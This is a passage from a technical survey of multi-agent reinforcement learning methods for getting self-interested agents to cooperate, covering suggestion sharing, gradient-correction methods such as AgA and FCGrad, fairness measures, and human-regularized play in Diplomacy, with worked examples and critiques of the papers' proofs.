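| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.2 |

Each round, the suggestion is 0.3 above the partner's current policy because the partner's approach is worth 3 to the predator making the suggestion. The partner's new policy ends up 0.1 below the suggestion because approaching reduces the partner's own reward by 1. The policy therefore rises by 0.2 per round, in proportion to the collective gradient of 3 − 1 = 2. Neither predator has access to the other's reward, but together they follow the gradient of the summed rewards.

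This only works if both predators use the same weight. The bound weights the distance between one agent's suggestion and another's policy according to how much is at stake for the agent making the suggestion. In constraint (c), Jin and colleagues instead use the stakes of the agent receiving the suggestion. The two weights are equal when all agents have similar rewards, but otherwise the difference can lead to the wrong result.

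Suppose that an action lowers agent 2's return by 3 and raises agent 1's by 1, and that agent 2's advantages are typically ten times as large as agent 1's. Agent 2's penalty weight is then also ten times as large. Relative to these weights, agent 1's gain is 1 and agent 2's loss is 0.3, so agent 2 learns to take the action even though the collective return falls by 2. Using the weights from the bound would prevent this, but the agents would have to share how large their advantages are.

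### Sharing values or policies instead

Other methods also aim to raise the collective return when each agent sees only its own reward. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), each agent estimates the value of every joint action. It adjusts the parameters of its estimate using its own reward, then averages them with its neighbours' parameters. After many rounds, all the estimates approach the value averaged across agents, and each agent uses its estimate to improve its policy.

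In the predation game, each predator estimates from its own data what the first predator's approach is worth. The first predator's estimate is −1 and the second's is +3. The average is +1, so the first predator learns to approach. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method converges when the value estimates are linear functions of fixed features. Every agent has to observe the full state and all agents' actions.

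*Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method for traffic signals and connected vehicles. Agents send their neighbours the outputs of their value functions instead of the functions' parameters. Each agent then estimates the value for the whole network by summing these outputs and dividing by the total number of agents. Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the policy gradient. The bound shrinks as agents receive values from more distant neighbours, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it shrinks by only about 1% for each further step through the network.

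The formula also adds these shared estimates of later rewards to the agent's own immediate reward, so it leaves out any immediate benefit to others, such as the one in the predation game.

A third approach is to share policies. In *Distributed off-Policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Policy Consensus* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2019), each agent learns one policy for the entire group, adjusts it to increase its own return, and averages the parameters with its neighbours'. Every agent in Suggestion Sharing also learns a policy for everybody, but Jin and colleagues only penalise disagreement instead of making the agents agree on one joint policy, as Zhang and Zavlanos do.

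Each of these methods keeps something private, but not the same thing.

| Method | What neighbours receive | What the agent does not send |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Parameters of its value estimate | Its reward and policy |
| Du and colleagues | Value estimates and predicted states | Parameters of its value estimate |
| Zhang and Zavlanos | Parameters of its policy for the group | Its reward and value estimate |
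| Jin and colleagues | Action probabilities and suggestions for visited states | Its reward, value estimate and parameters |

### What the experiments found

Jin and colleagues compared Suggestion Sharing with these three methods and two others. One trained a central critic on the sum of all rewards. The other gave agents a bonus for behaviour that the designer considered kind, such as cleaning the river in Cleanup or leaving apples uneaten in Harvest. All the methods used PPO, with five seeds per task.

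The tasks included small versions of Cleanup and Harvest, with episodes of 100 steps. In the third task, navigation, three agents on a five-by-five grid had to reach their own landmarks without colliding. The fourth task was predation, with eight predators and episodes of 30 steps.

Suggestion Sharing matched or exceeded the methods that shared values or policy parameters on all four tasks. It learned faster than policy sharing, which did better than either form of value sharing. In some tasks it also did better than the central critic, which had access to every reward. Jin and colleagues suspect that the centrally trained agents rarely experienced successful cooperation and so had little to learn from, whereas a suggestion can encourage cooperation before it has happened. The bonus for kind behaviour worked best in one task, but a designer has to know in advance which actions deserve it.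 In the navigation task, no single action counts as cooperative, so Jin and colleagues could not apply the bonus.

The clearest evidence comes from predation with two agents. By the end of training, both predators almost always approached the prey. Each had also learned to almost always suggest approaching, and the difference between suggestions and policies had fallen close to zero.

The average return in the eight-predator version is harder to interpret. If all eight approach, the average payoff is −1. If only one approaches, it gets −16 and the others get 0, for an average of −2. If none approach, the average is −15. A group in which one predator takes the whole penalty scores almost as well as a group in which all eight cooperate, so a high average doesn't show that everyone cooperated.

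When Jin and colleagues removed the penalties by setting ρ to zero, performance dropped sharply. The agents still learned suggestions, but nothing made them follow the ones they received. Exchanging information was therefore not enough to produce cooperation. But the test removed both penalties at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of following suggestions from the effect of keeping them realistic.

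The penalty coefficient ρ also varied widely between tasks, from 0.1 in Harvest and predation to 1 in navigation and 1,000 in Cleanup. In the toy game, two predators acting at random have an average advantage size of 1.5, so a coefficient of 0.1 would give a weight of 0.15, too low for any cooperation. The agents in the full game cooperated anyway, possibly because their advantage estimates included noise from the rest of the episode, which increased the penalty without increasing the gain from defecting. Although the toy calculation shows how the penalty works, it doesn't establish how strong the penalty must be in practice.

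### Networks, messages and privacy

If each of N agents learns a policy for every agent, the group has to train N² policy networks. That is 64 networks for eight predators, and it would be 10,000 for 100 agents. Jin and colleagues suggest giving each agent one network with a separate output for each policy. They also tried to reduce the overhead by having each predator exchange suggestions with fewer others, or only after every second update. Having fewer partners affected performance less than communicating half as often, and both versions remained competitive.

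Privacy is one of the main arguments for the method, and Jin and colleagues say the agents exchange "only action suggestions". But in their algorithm, each agent also sends its neighbours its policy's action probabilities in every state it visited. A neighbour that collects enough of these could train a close copy of the policy. In the electricity example, that copy would reveal when a household tends to use power, the kind of information the household wanted to protect.

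The suggestions also reveal some information, since they depend on what the sender would gain. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal privacy guarantee and haven't measured how much the messages reveal. They claim only that agents disclose less than they would by sharing rewards, values or whole policies.

### Why would a selfish agent comply?

At the end of the toy calculation, both predators approach with probability 0.9, and each has an expected payoff of −1.2. If one drops its penalty and stays away while the other continues to approach at the same rate, the defector's expected payoff rises to −0.3 and its partner's falls to −3.9. The partner has no way to respond, because its penalty depends only on what the defector suggests, not on what the defector does. A defector can therefore keep suggesting cooperation and benefiting from it.

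An agent can also gain by sending false suggestions. Jin and colleagues assume that each agent truthfully sends the suggestion it learned under constraint (b). Suppose that full cooperation lowers the partner's reward by 3 and raises the suggesting agent's by only 1. With w = 2.5 for both agents, the truthful suggestion is 0.1 above the partner's current behaviour and the partner's best response is 0.3 below the suggestion, so cooperation falls to zero, as it should when it lowers the total reward. But if the agent always suggests full cooperation, the partner settles at 0.7, which raises the suggesting agent's reward by 0.7 and lowers the partner's by 2.1.

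Economists who study recommendations have a condition for when a selfish agent will follow one. As *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, this obedience condition requires that, for every alternative action a′,

sum over states of P(state) × P(a recommended in that state) × [ reward of a − reward of a′ ] ≥ 0

The recommended action must offer the agent at least as high an expected reward as any other action, given what the agent can infer about the state from the recommendation. A sender with private knowledge can often meet this condition, because the receiver learns something useful from its recommendation. But in the two-predator game, the reward for staying away is always 1 higher, so a recommendation to approach can never meet it. The agents in the experiments followed such recommendations only because they were trained with the penalty.

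Recommendations may work better in Harvest, where an agent can benefit from holding back if everyone else does the same. Even then, the agent has to trust that the others will comply. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which an agent expects cooperation only from those invited before it. In one of its examples, the recommendation meets the ordinary condition because an agent gains 0.5 by cooperating if all the others do, but it fails the stricter test.

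If the recommendation isn't enough, a third party can act for the agents. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that selfish defectors can exploit agents trained only to maximise the group's welfare. They introduce a mediator that takes over an agent's actions only if the agent agrees.

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other gets −5. A mediator acts for any agent that hands over control, cooperating if both have done so and defecting otherwise. Handing over control is never worse than acting alone, and if the other agent has also handed over control, it gives the agent 2 rather than at most 0. An agent that hands over control can't secretly defect afterward, as it could after agreeing to a suggestion.

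Ivanov and colleagues found that a mediator trained only to maximise welfare could lead agents to opt out, either because its goals differed from theirs or because they preferred to exploit the agents it controlled. Adding constraints that made participation worthwhile solved this. The agents' owners still have to trust the mediator to act for them.

Two agents that meet repeatedly may not need a third party. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) train an agent that sees only its own reward but can punish defection, in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It estimates how an action affects the partner by calculating what it would receive if their roles were reversed. It adds this estimate, weighted by α, to its own expected return to learn a cooperative policy, and subtracts it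 to learn a hostile one.

In the predation game, if the partner's response stays the same, approaching subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and adds 3α, so the first policy cooperates when α is above one third. The agent keeps a running score of its partner's cooperation and uses it to switch between the two policies.

Morri and colleagues tested the method on repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and on a small version of Cleanup. A single agent that switched policies in this way could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. Those learners didn't have to accept a penalty, because cooperating had become the better way to raise their own returns.

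Swapping the roles requires both players to have the same actions and similar incentives, though their rewards can differ in size. The method also works only for two players, where it is clear who has defected and whom to punish. In a group of eight, punishing one defector could also harm the agents that cooperated.

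## Correcting the direction of learning when the two goals conflict

In Suggestion Sharing, penalties on the distance between policies turn the agents towards the collective gradient only indirectly. Two other methods change the update directly. Each agent computes one gradient from its own return and another from the collective return, then uses a formula to combine them into a single direction. Neither method needs a reference policy, but the agents must share their rewards during training.

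### Altruistic Gradient Adjustment

Li and colleagues, whose public goods game has served as the main example so far, call their method Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). They state it for losses, which are returns with the sign reversed. For returns, the update is

c + λ (g + k), with k = −H c

Here c is the collective gradient, g is the list of the agents' own gradients, and λ sets the strength of the correction. H contains the second derivatives of the collective return, which measure how the collective gradient changes as the parameters change.

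The term k is the direction in which the collective gradient shrinks fastest, so it leads to places where the collective return is flat. A flat place may be a peak or the bottom of a valley. Near a peak, k points uphill along with c. Near the bottom of a valley, it points back down, against c. AgA therefore chooses the sign of λ at every update, using the sign of

(c · k) × ((g + k) · k)

where the dot stands for the sum of entry-by-entry products, as in the test for gradient conflict. The first factor is positive near a peak and negative near the bottom of a valley. As long as the agents' own gradients don't strongly oppose k, the second factor is positive, so AgA moves towards peaks and away from valleys.

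But λ also multiplies g, so a negative λ moves each agent against its own interest. This can happen in the public goods game if each player's contribution is an S-shaped (logistic) function of one parameter, which keeps the contribution between 0 and 1. At a contribution of 0.7, the collective gradient is 0.105, the player's own gradient is −0.053 and k is 0.004. The second factor is negative, so λ is too. With a strength of 1, the setting Li and colleagues used in this game, the update is 0.105 + 0.048 = 0.153. Because AgA has reversed the player's own gradient, the player moves towards contributing about 1.5 times as fast as it would by following the collective gradient alone.

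This may explain AgA's lead in that game. AgA reached a summed payoff of 2.90 out of a possible 3, compared with 2.81 for learning on the summed payoff directly, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. As a function of the contributions alone, the summed payoff is linear, so k and λ would both be zero and the two methods would be identical. The lead therefore depends on how the parameters determine the contributions.

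Li and colleagues also offer a proof that, near a peak, the sign rule turns the update closer to k. The proof tracks how λ changes the angle between the update and k but treats the update's length as constant, although λ changes that too. The result can fail, so the case for AgA depends on its experiments. Suppose two players each control one coordinate, and the collective return is highest at (0, 0) and falls off equally in all directions. At (−1, 0), both c and k are (1, 0), which points straight at the peak. If the players' own gradients are (0, 1), the rule makes λ positive, and with a strength of 1 the update is (2, 1), which is 27 degrees off the direction of the peak. With a strength of 100, the value Li and colleagues used in their larger games, it is 45 degrees off.

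### AgA in larger games

Li and colleagues tested AgA in Cleanup and Harvest with five agents and three seeds. In their version of the games, agents can fire a beam that lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so selfish agents can shoot others to keep the apples for themselves.

In Cleanup, AgA reached a total reward of 105.15, which is still only about 21 per agent over a 1,000-step episode. Its total was about 56% higher than that of the runner-up, a method that adds part of the group's reward to each agent's own. In Harvest, AgA led the next best method by 33.55, or roughly 5%, based on the totals of between 500 and 750 shown on Li and colleagues' poster.

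The third test, Selfish-MMM2, is a StarCraft battle in which ten units of three types fight a larger enemy force. Each unit's reward is the damage it inflicts, minus a penalty if it dies, so the medivac, which heals others instead of attacking, can't gain reward and does best by staying out of danger. AgA won 92.64% of battles against the game's built-in opponent, more than any other method. However, the win rate measures the team's success and is a poor measure of how individual units fared.

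The sign rule helped in all three games. When Li and colleagues removed it, learning went about as well at first but ended at a lower level. Of the four values of λ they tried (0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000), 100 gave the best group results.

However, the comparison in Cleanup and Harvest doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient correction, because AgA also had a different collective goal. For each agent i, Li and colleagues added to the summed rewards a term proportional to

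arctan( total reward of the other agents / reward of agent i )

With five agents, these terms add up to 6.63 if all rewards are equal and 6.28 if one agent gets everything, so the goal slightly favours equality. An older method that corrects gradients without using the agents' own gradients had the same collective goal but did worse than AgA, so the extra term can't explain all of AgA's lead.

AgA also takes more computation per step. It needs only the product of H and c, which is much faster to compute than H itself, but each step in the public goods game still took 2.74 times as long as a step of ordinary selfish learning. AgA partly offset this by needing fewer steps, 1,389 over 50 runs compared with 3,252 for learning on the summed payoff. In total it took about 14% longer.

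### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

A simpler correction comes from training one network on several tasks, where an update that helps with one task can harm another. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCGrad, which acts when two tasks' gradients conflict. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then combines the results.

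Kim and Sycara adapted the idea to agents with individual and collective goals. Their method, FCGrad, corrects only one of the two gradients and uses the result as the whole update. The choice depends on whether the agent's expected return is below or above the average of all agents. With g for the agent's own gradient and c for the gradient of the average return, the rule is:

- If g · c ≥ 0, there is no conflict, and the update is (1 − β) g + β c.
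- If they conflict and the agent's return is at or below the average, the update is g − ( g · c / c · c ) c.
- If they conflict and the agent's return is above the average, the update is c − ( g · c / g · g ) g.

An agent that is behind may try to increase its own return in any way that leaves the average return unchanged, while one that is ahead must raise the average without lowering its own return.

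Suppose an agent's own gradient g is (1, 0) and the collective gradient c is (−0.5, 1). The two conflict because g · c = −0.5. If the agent is behind, its update is g + (0.5/1.25)c = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), where 1.25 is c · c. The table compares this update with those from other rules. Its last two columns show how fast each return changes at the start of the step.

| Rule | Update | Own return | Average return |
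|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | (1, 0) | +1 | −0.5 |
| Collective gradient | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +1.25 |
| Average of the two | (0.25, 0.5) | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| PCGrad, averaged | (0.4, 0.7) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| FCGrad, agent behind | (0.8, 0.4) | +0.8 | 0 |
| FCGrad, agent ahead | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

PCGrad treats the two goals alike, whereas FCGrad gives the whole gain to whichever return is lower. Each agent trains a separate value network for each return and computes both gradients with PPO.

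### Measuring fairness

FCGrad is meant to produce fair outcomes as well as good ones, so the group's total reward isn't enough to judge it. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of the returns, from egalitarian welfare, the return of the worst-off agent. Kim and Sycara use a family of measures that includes both. For returns r₁ to r_N, it is

sum of rᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or the sum of ln rᵢ when α = 1

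At α = 0, this ranks outcomes by the mean return, and at α = 1 by the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any agent gets very little. As α approaches infinity, the ranking depends only on the lowest return.

Two other measures depend only on how evenly the returns are spread, not on their size. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences in return between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, divided by 2N times the total return. Jain's index is the square of the total return divided by N times the sum of the squared returns. When all returns are equal, the Gini coefficient is 0 and Jain's index is 1.

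| Returns of four agents | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Gini | Jain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 4, 4 | 10 | 7.9 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last group scores as well as the second on the Gini coefficient and Jain's index, although its members get an eighth as much. A low Gini coefficient is therefore desirable only if the returns are also high.

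### FCGrad's results

Kim and Sycara changed three games from Guo and colleagues' SocialJax suite to give some agents a built-in advantage. They ran each method with four seeds.

In Unfair Coins, a green and a red agent collect coins, and fifteen in sixteen coins are green. Collecting any coin gives an agent a reward of 1, but collecting one of the other agent's colour also reduces the other agent's reward by 2. If each agent takes only its own colour, then for every 16 coins the green agent gets 15 and the red agent gets 1. For the two to earn the same while collecting every coin, the red agent has to take an average of 3.5 green coins out of every 16. Both then get 4.5, so the minimum reward rises from 1 to 4.5 while the mean falls from 8 to 4.5.

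FCGrad's two agents ended with nearly identical returns, and the lower of the two was higher than the lowest return under any other method. Agents trained on the collective return mostly kept to their own colours, which left the red agent with very little. With individual rewards, the red agent did better than the green one. Kim and Sycara suggest that the green agent received so many penalties early on that it had trouble learning. The Gini coefficient for individual rewards was 0.509. It can't exceed 0.5 when both agents have positive returns, so one agent must have had a negative return in at least some runs.

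In Cleanup and Harvest, four agents always started in the same places. In Cleanup, two started near the waste and two near the orchard, while in Harvest, two started near the apples and two further away. Agents trained on the collective return in Cleanup settled into fixed roles, with one taking most of the apples and another mainly cleaning. FCGrad matched their mean return and had the highest geometric mean and minimum return. In Harvest, it had the highest mean, geometric mean and minimum return.

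The table gives the Gini coefficients. "Weighted" means the agents use the weighted average of the two gradients even when the gradients conflict. Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when that agent earns more or less than the others.

| | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective return only** | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| **Own return only** | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
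| **Inequity aversion** | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| **Weighted** | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| **PCGrad** | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| **AgA** | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| **FCGrad** | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Harvest, inequity aversion gave slightly fairer results than FCGrad, but its agents earned little, so they were sharing a small total more equally. PCGrad also scored slightly higher than FCGrad on Jain's fairness index (0.965 against 0.959).

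Much of FCGrad's advantage in the other two games also appears without its conflict rule. The weighted average alone reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.474 to 0.048 in Unfair Coins and from 0.558 to 0.266 in Cleanup, and the conflict rule added a smaller improvement. Kim and Sycara set the weight β separately for each game, at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, whereas PCGrad always weights both gradients equally. This equal weighting may explain why PCGrad did worse than the weighted average in Cleanup, where agents need a strong collective incentive to start cleaning.

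### Why the two papers disagree about AgA

AgA performed best in every comparison in its own paper. In Kim and Sycara's experiments, it failed to learn well in Cleanup, and in Harvest it did better than agents with individual rewards but worse than FCGrad. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Kim and Sycara |
|---|---|---|
| **Game code** | Older version with a costly beam | SocialJax |
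| **Agents** | 5 | 4 |
| **Policy networks under AgA** | One shared by all agents | One for each agent |
| **Collective goal** | Summed rewards plus a term favouring equality | Average return |
| **Strength of λ** | 100 | Not reported |
| **Seeds** | 3 | 4 |

Kim and Sycara's fixed starting positions also give each agent a reason to specialise, which makes equal returns harder to reach. That might explain AgA's poor fairness scores, but not its failure to learn in Cleanup. The value of λ is a more likely cause of that failure, since it affected the results considerably in Li and colleagues' tests and the best value could easily differ in another version of the game.

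The formula may also contain a mistake. Kim and Sycara restate AgA for returns but keep the plus sign that the second-derivative term has for losses, and they do the same in the rule for the sign of λ. Near a peak where the second-derivative term is large, their printed version makes λ negative. This leaves the second-derivative term pointing the right way but reverses each agent's own gradient. Their code would still be correct if it works with losses, as most training code does.

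Neither paper settles which method is better. Each tested a rival method under conditions that the rival's designers hadn't chosen, and Li and colleagues' results also depend on a collective goal that favours equality. A fair test would use both versions of the games and tune λ as carefully as β. So far, the evidence indicates that AgA can raise the group's reward well above that of selfish learners, but that this success doesn't carry over reliably to new settings.

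### When the projected update is zero

Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough FCGrad step never lowers an agent's own return or the average return. A step of zero meets this condition, and in the public goods game every step is zero. The gradient of a player's own payoff is −0.25 and the gradient of the average payoff is +0.25. Because these are directly opposed, removing the conflicting part of either one leaves zero, so both players stay where they started. A weighted sum of the two gradients would move them towards contributing. With a weight of β = 0.7 on the average payoff's gradient, the update is 0.3 × (−0.25) + 0.7 × 0.25 = +0.1.

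When a player makes a single choice between two actions, both returns depend on the network only through the probability of choosing one of the actions. The two gradients are therefore multiples of the same vector, so when they conflict, they point in exactly opposite directions, and a larger network wouldn't help. In games with many situations, an agent can usually find a change that improves one return without reducing the other.

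PCGrad has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the best solution or a point where the two tasks' gradients are exactly opposed, provided both tasks have bowl-shaped losses. They argue that random variation in the training data makes exact opposition unlikely in practice. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes the end point as Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small change improves both tasks.

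Stopping there is reasonable for one network learning two tasks. In the public goods game, however, it is reasonable only when each player's parameters are considered separately. If both players raised their contributions together, both would gain. FCGrad can't find this improvement because each agent considers only changes to its own policy.

### All agents updating at once

FCGrad's proof also treats both returns as functions of one agent's parameters, with the other agents' policies fixed, but in training all agents update at once. Kim and Sycara conclude that every agent's return improves along with the average, but the improvement holds only for the average.

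To a first approximation, no agent's update lowers the average return, so the combined effect of small updates doesn't lower it either. An individual agent's return can still fall. Suppose there are two agents and the one that is behind takes a step of 0.01 in the direction (0.8, 0.4) from the example above. Its return rises by 0.008 and the average stays the same, so the other agent's return must fall by 0.008. If the other agent also faces a conflict, its update raises the average without changing its own return, so it doesn't recover the loss. The method produces equality in Unfair Coins this way, since the green agent's return has to fall for the red agent's to catch up.

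Even the average can fall slightly. A step at right angles to the collective gradient doesn't change the average at first, but if the collective return curves downwards on both sides, the step ends lower than it started. The loss is proportional to the square of the step size, so it is usually small.

A proof that covers joint updates needs one quantity that all agents raise. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) gives such a proof for an idealised update that climbs a single function Φ. Each step raises Φ by at least the squared length of the step divided by twice the step size, so learning can't cycle. But stable learning isn't necessarily cooperative. In the public goods game, the gradients of the function −0.25 × (a₁ + a₂) are exactly the players' selfish gradients, and climbing it leads both players to contribute nothing.

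### Do conflicts keep coming back?

In their second theorem, Kim and Sycara state that the gap between an agent's return and the average shrinks to zero. If this holds for all agents, their returns become equal. They assume that as long as a gap remains, another conflict will eventually occur. FCGrad needs these conflicts because it directs the gain to the lower return only when the gradients conflict. When the gradients agree, the weighted average can widen the gap. For example, FCGrad would reinforce a skill that raises a leading agent's own return by 2 and the average by 1.

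Kim and Sycara defend the assumption by pointing out that agents in mixed-motive games still face conflicting interests near an equilibrium. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in practice, partly because β affects which situations the agents reach.

Even recurring conflicts may be too rare to close the gap, because the theorem requires step sizes that shrink over time, such as 1/t at step t. If conflicts occurred only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the step sizes would total only 2 at those steps, which might not be enough to close a large gap. The proof doesn't address this possibility. It also relies on steps without conflict having a limited total effect on the gap, but the inequality it uses to show this points the opposite way from its own condition on step sizes. The theorem therefore remains unproved, and the evidence that FCGrad equalises returns comes from the three games.

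### Letting agents choose whether to take part

Under FCGrad, agents that are ahead of the average sacrifice the most, because they must give up any gain that would lower it. Their owners could get higher returns by having them follow their own gradients again. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes participation voluntary. It uses "egoism" for an agent's own return, "utilitarianism" for the average return, and "egalitarianism" for small squared differences between each agent's reward and the average.

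Their method goes back to limiting distance. A central federation trains one policy for utilitarianism and another for egalitarianism. Each agent then maximises

own return − (λᵤ / 2) × ‖θ − ω‖² − (λₑ / 2) × ‖θ − ω̄‖²

where θ, ω and ω̄ are the parameters of the agent's own policy, the utilitarian policy and the egalitarian policy. The double bars mean the length of the difference. This penalizes distance between the networks' parameters, whereas IRAT penalizes distance between action probabilities. Two networks can have quite different parameters and still behave alike, so the penalty may restrict an agent even when its behaviour already matches the federation's.

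Dong and colleagues prove that training approaches a region of fixed size around a solution, but not necessarily the solution. The region grows with the differences between the agents' own gradients, so the guarantee is weakest where their interests differ most. The proof also requires λᵤ to be more than 2.8 times the sum of λₑ and L, where L bounds how quickly the agents' gradients can change. The experiments use λᵤ = 1 and λₑ = 0.1, so L would have to be below about 0.25, which may not hold for a neural network.

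In Cleanup and Harvest with three and five agents, the method achieved higher collective returns than earlier approaches such as inequity aversion. It also spread rewards about as evenly as an older version with compulsory participation. In three simpler resource-sharing tasks, compulsory participation gave the highest total reward, and a federation of half the agents did somewhat worse. Ordinary selfish learners matched the half-federation's total, so individual and collective rewards conflicted little in those tasks.

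A second version has no central policies. Agents form local groups and average their parameters or their gradients, with each gradient computed from the agent's own return. This version also did well, but averaging selfish gradients can't by itself produce cooperation. In the public goods game, both players' gradients are −0.25, so their average is too. The benefit in Cleanup and Harvest must come from something else, perhaps from agents learning from each other's experience.

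The most important result for separate owners is that agents outside the federation earned less reward than those inside it in all three resource-sharing tasks. If this held generally, self-interest would be reason enough to join. But in the printed algorithm, only participants save the parameters they have just learned. If the code does the same, the outsiders earned less because they weren't learning at all. A better test would let an outsider train normally on its own reward while the others stay in the federation, since that is what an owner who left would do.

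## Staying close to human play in the game of Diplomacy

The reference policies so far have come from the agents' own training or from what other agents ask for. An agent that has to cooperate with people needs to know what they expect, so for the board game Diplomacy, researchers at Meta and several universities used a policy trained to imitate recorded human games. An agent's owner can have a selfish reason to accept this reference, because an agent that ignores human habits makes a poor ally.

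### Alliances in a game with one winner

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. A player who holds 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its ground, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Players can hardly win without support from other players, but no rule makes them keep an agreement.

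If nobody wins outright, researchers usually give each player a score equal to the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players. Suppose six players hold five centres each and the seventh holds four. Players A and B then divide C's centres between them, and later A takes three from B. The table shows each player's score if the game ended at that point.

| | A | B | C | D, E and F (each) | G |
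|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| **A and B defeat C** | 31% | 24% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| **A betrays B** | 53% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 7% |

Players A and B both gain from their alliance, and A then gains from breaking it. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so their collective return never changes, and cooperation means helping an ally at the expense of everyone else. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) therefore describes the game as zero-sum, although players need coalitions.

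### Conventions that people do not share

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can in principle learn an unbeatable policy through self-play, or training against copies of itself. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA this way, without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games.

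The result was very different in the seven-player game, where DORA was a strong player among its own copies but below average among human-like agents. Bakhtin and colleagues used the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and communicate only through their orders. Seven equal players would average a score of 14.3%. One DORA agent scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORA agents.

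Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the need to coordinate. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so two allies have to choose the same target and agree on who attacks and who supports. Several arrangements may work equally well, but an agent that has learned one of them fails with partners who use another. Even two DORA agents from separate training runs were incompatible, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone against six copies of the other. More self-play would not help, because an agent cannot work out from the rules which arrangement people use.

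### How piKL combines payoff and human habit

Imitating people avoids this problem but produces weaker play than that of the experts imitated. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. Each player's policy π maximises

expected payoff − λ × KL(π, τ)

where τ is the policy imitated from human games and λ is the weight on the KL divergence between the two. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

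τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff. The formula starts from how often people choose the action and multiplies that by a factor that grows with the payoff.

Suppose in some position people support their ally 90% of the time and attack it 10%. Supporting leads to an expected score of 0.25 and attacking to 0.30.

| Weight λ | Factor for attacking, relative to supporting | Probability of attacking |
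|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 0.94 |

At a high weight the agent does roughly what people do, and at a low weight it takes the action with the higher payoff. When two actions have the same payoff, their factors are equal, so at any weight above zero the agent chooses between them in the same ratio as people do. piKL therefore picks the human convention from several that would work equally well.

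The payoffs also depend on the other players' simultaneous actions. On each turn, piKL selects up to 30 likely actions per player. In each iteration, it draws an action for every player, updates each action's average payoff against the actions drawn for the others, and recomputes all the policies with the formula. The agent then plays its average policy over all iterations.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, after enough cycles, the final policy's divergence from human play is at most the largest possible payoff divided by λ. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, so an agent could still always choose an action that people choose only once in 22,000 times. The experiments are better evidence that the policies stay close to human play.

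In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitating agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than planning without a penalty and predicted human orders more accurately. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders correctly. Because a mild penalty raised the agent's own score, a selfish owner would choose to apply it.

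### Diplodocus

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty only when choosing a move. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also applied it during self-play training, to produce an agent called Diplodocus. Earlier agents that started from a policy imitating human play and then trained without the penalty had still drifted away from human play.

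While planning, Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it models some players as sticking to human habits and others as mostly pursuing their own score. But it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. At that weight, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies an order's relative probability by about 22,000. Human play therefore influences Diplodocus's training and its predictions of other players, but barely restrains its own orders after the first turn.

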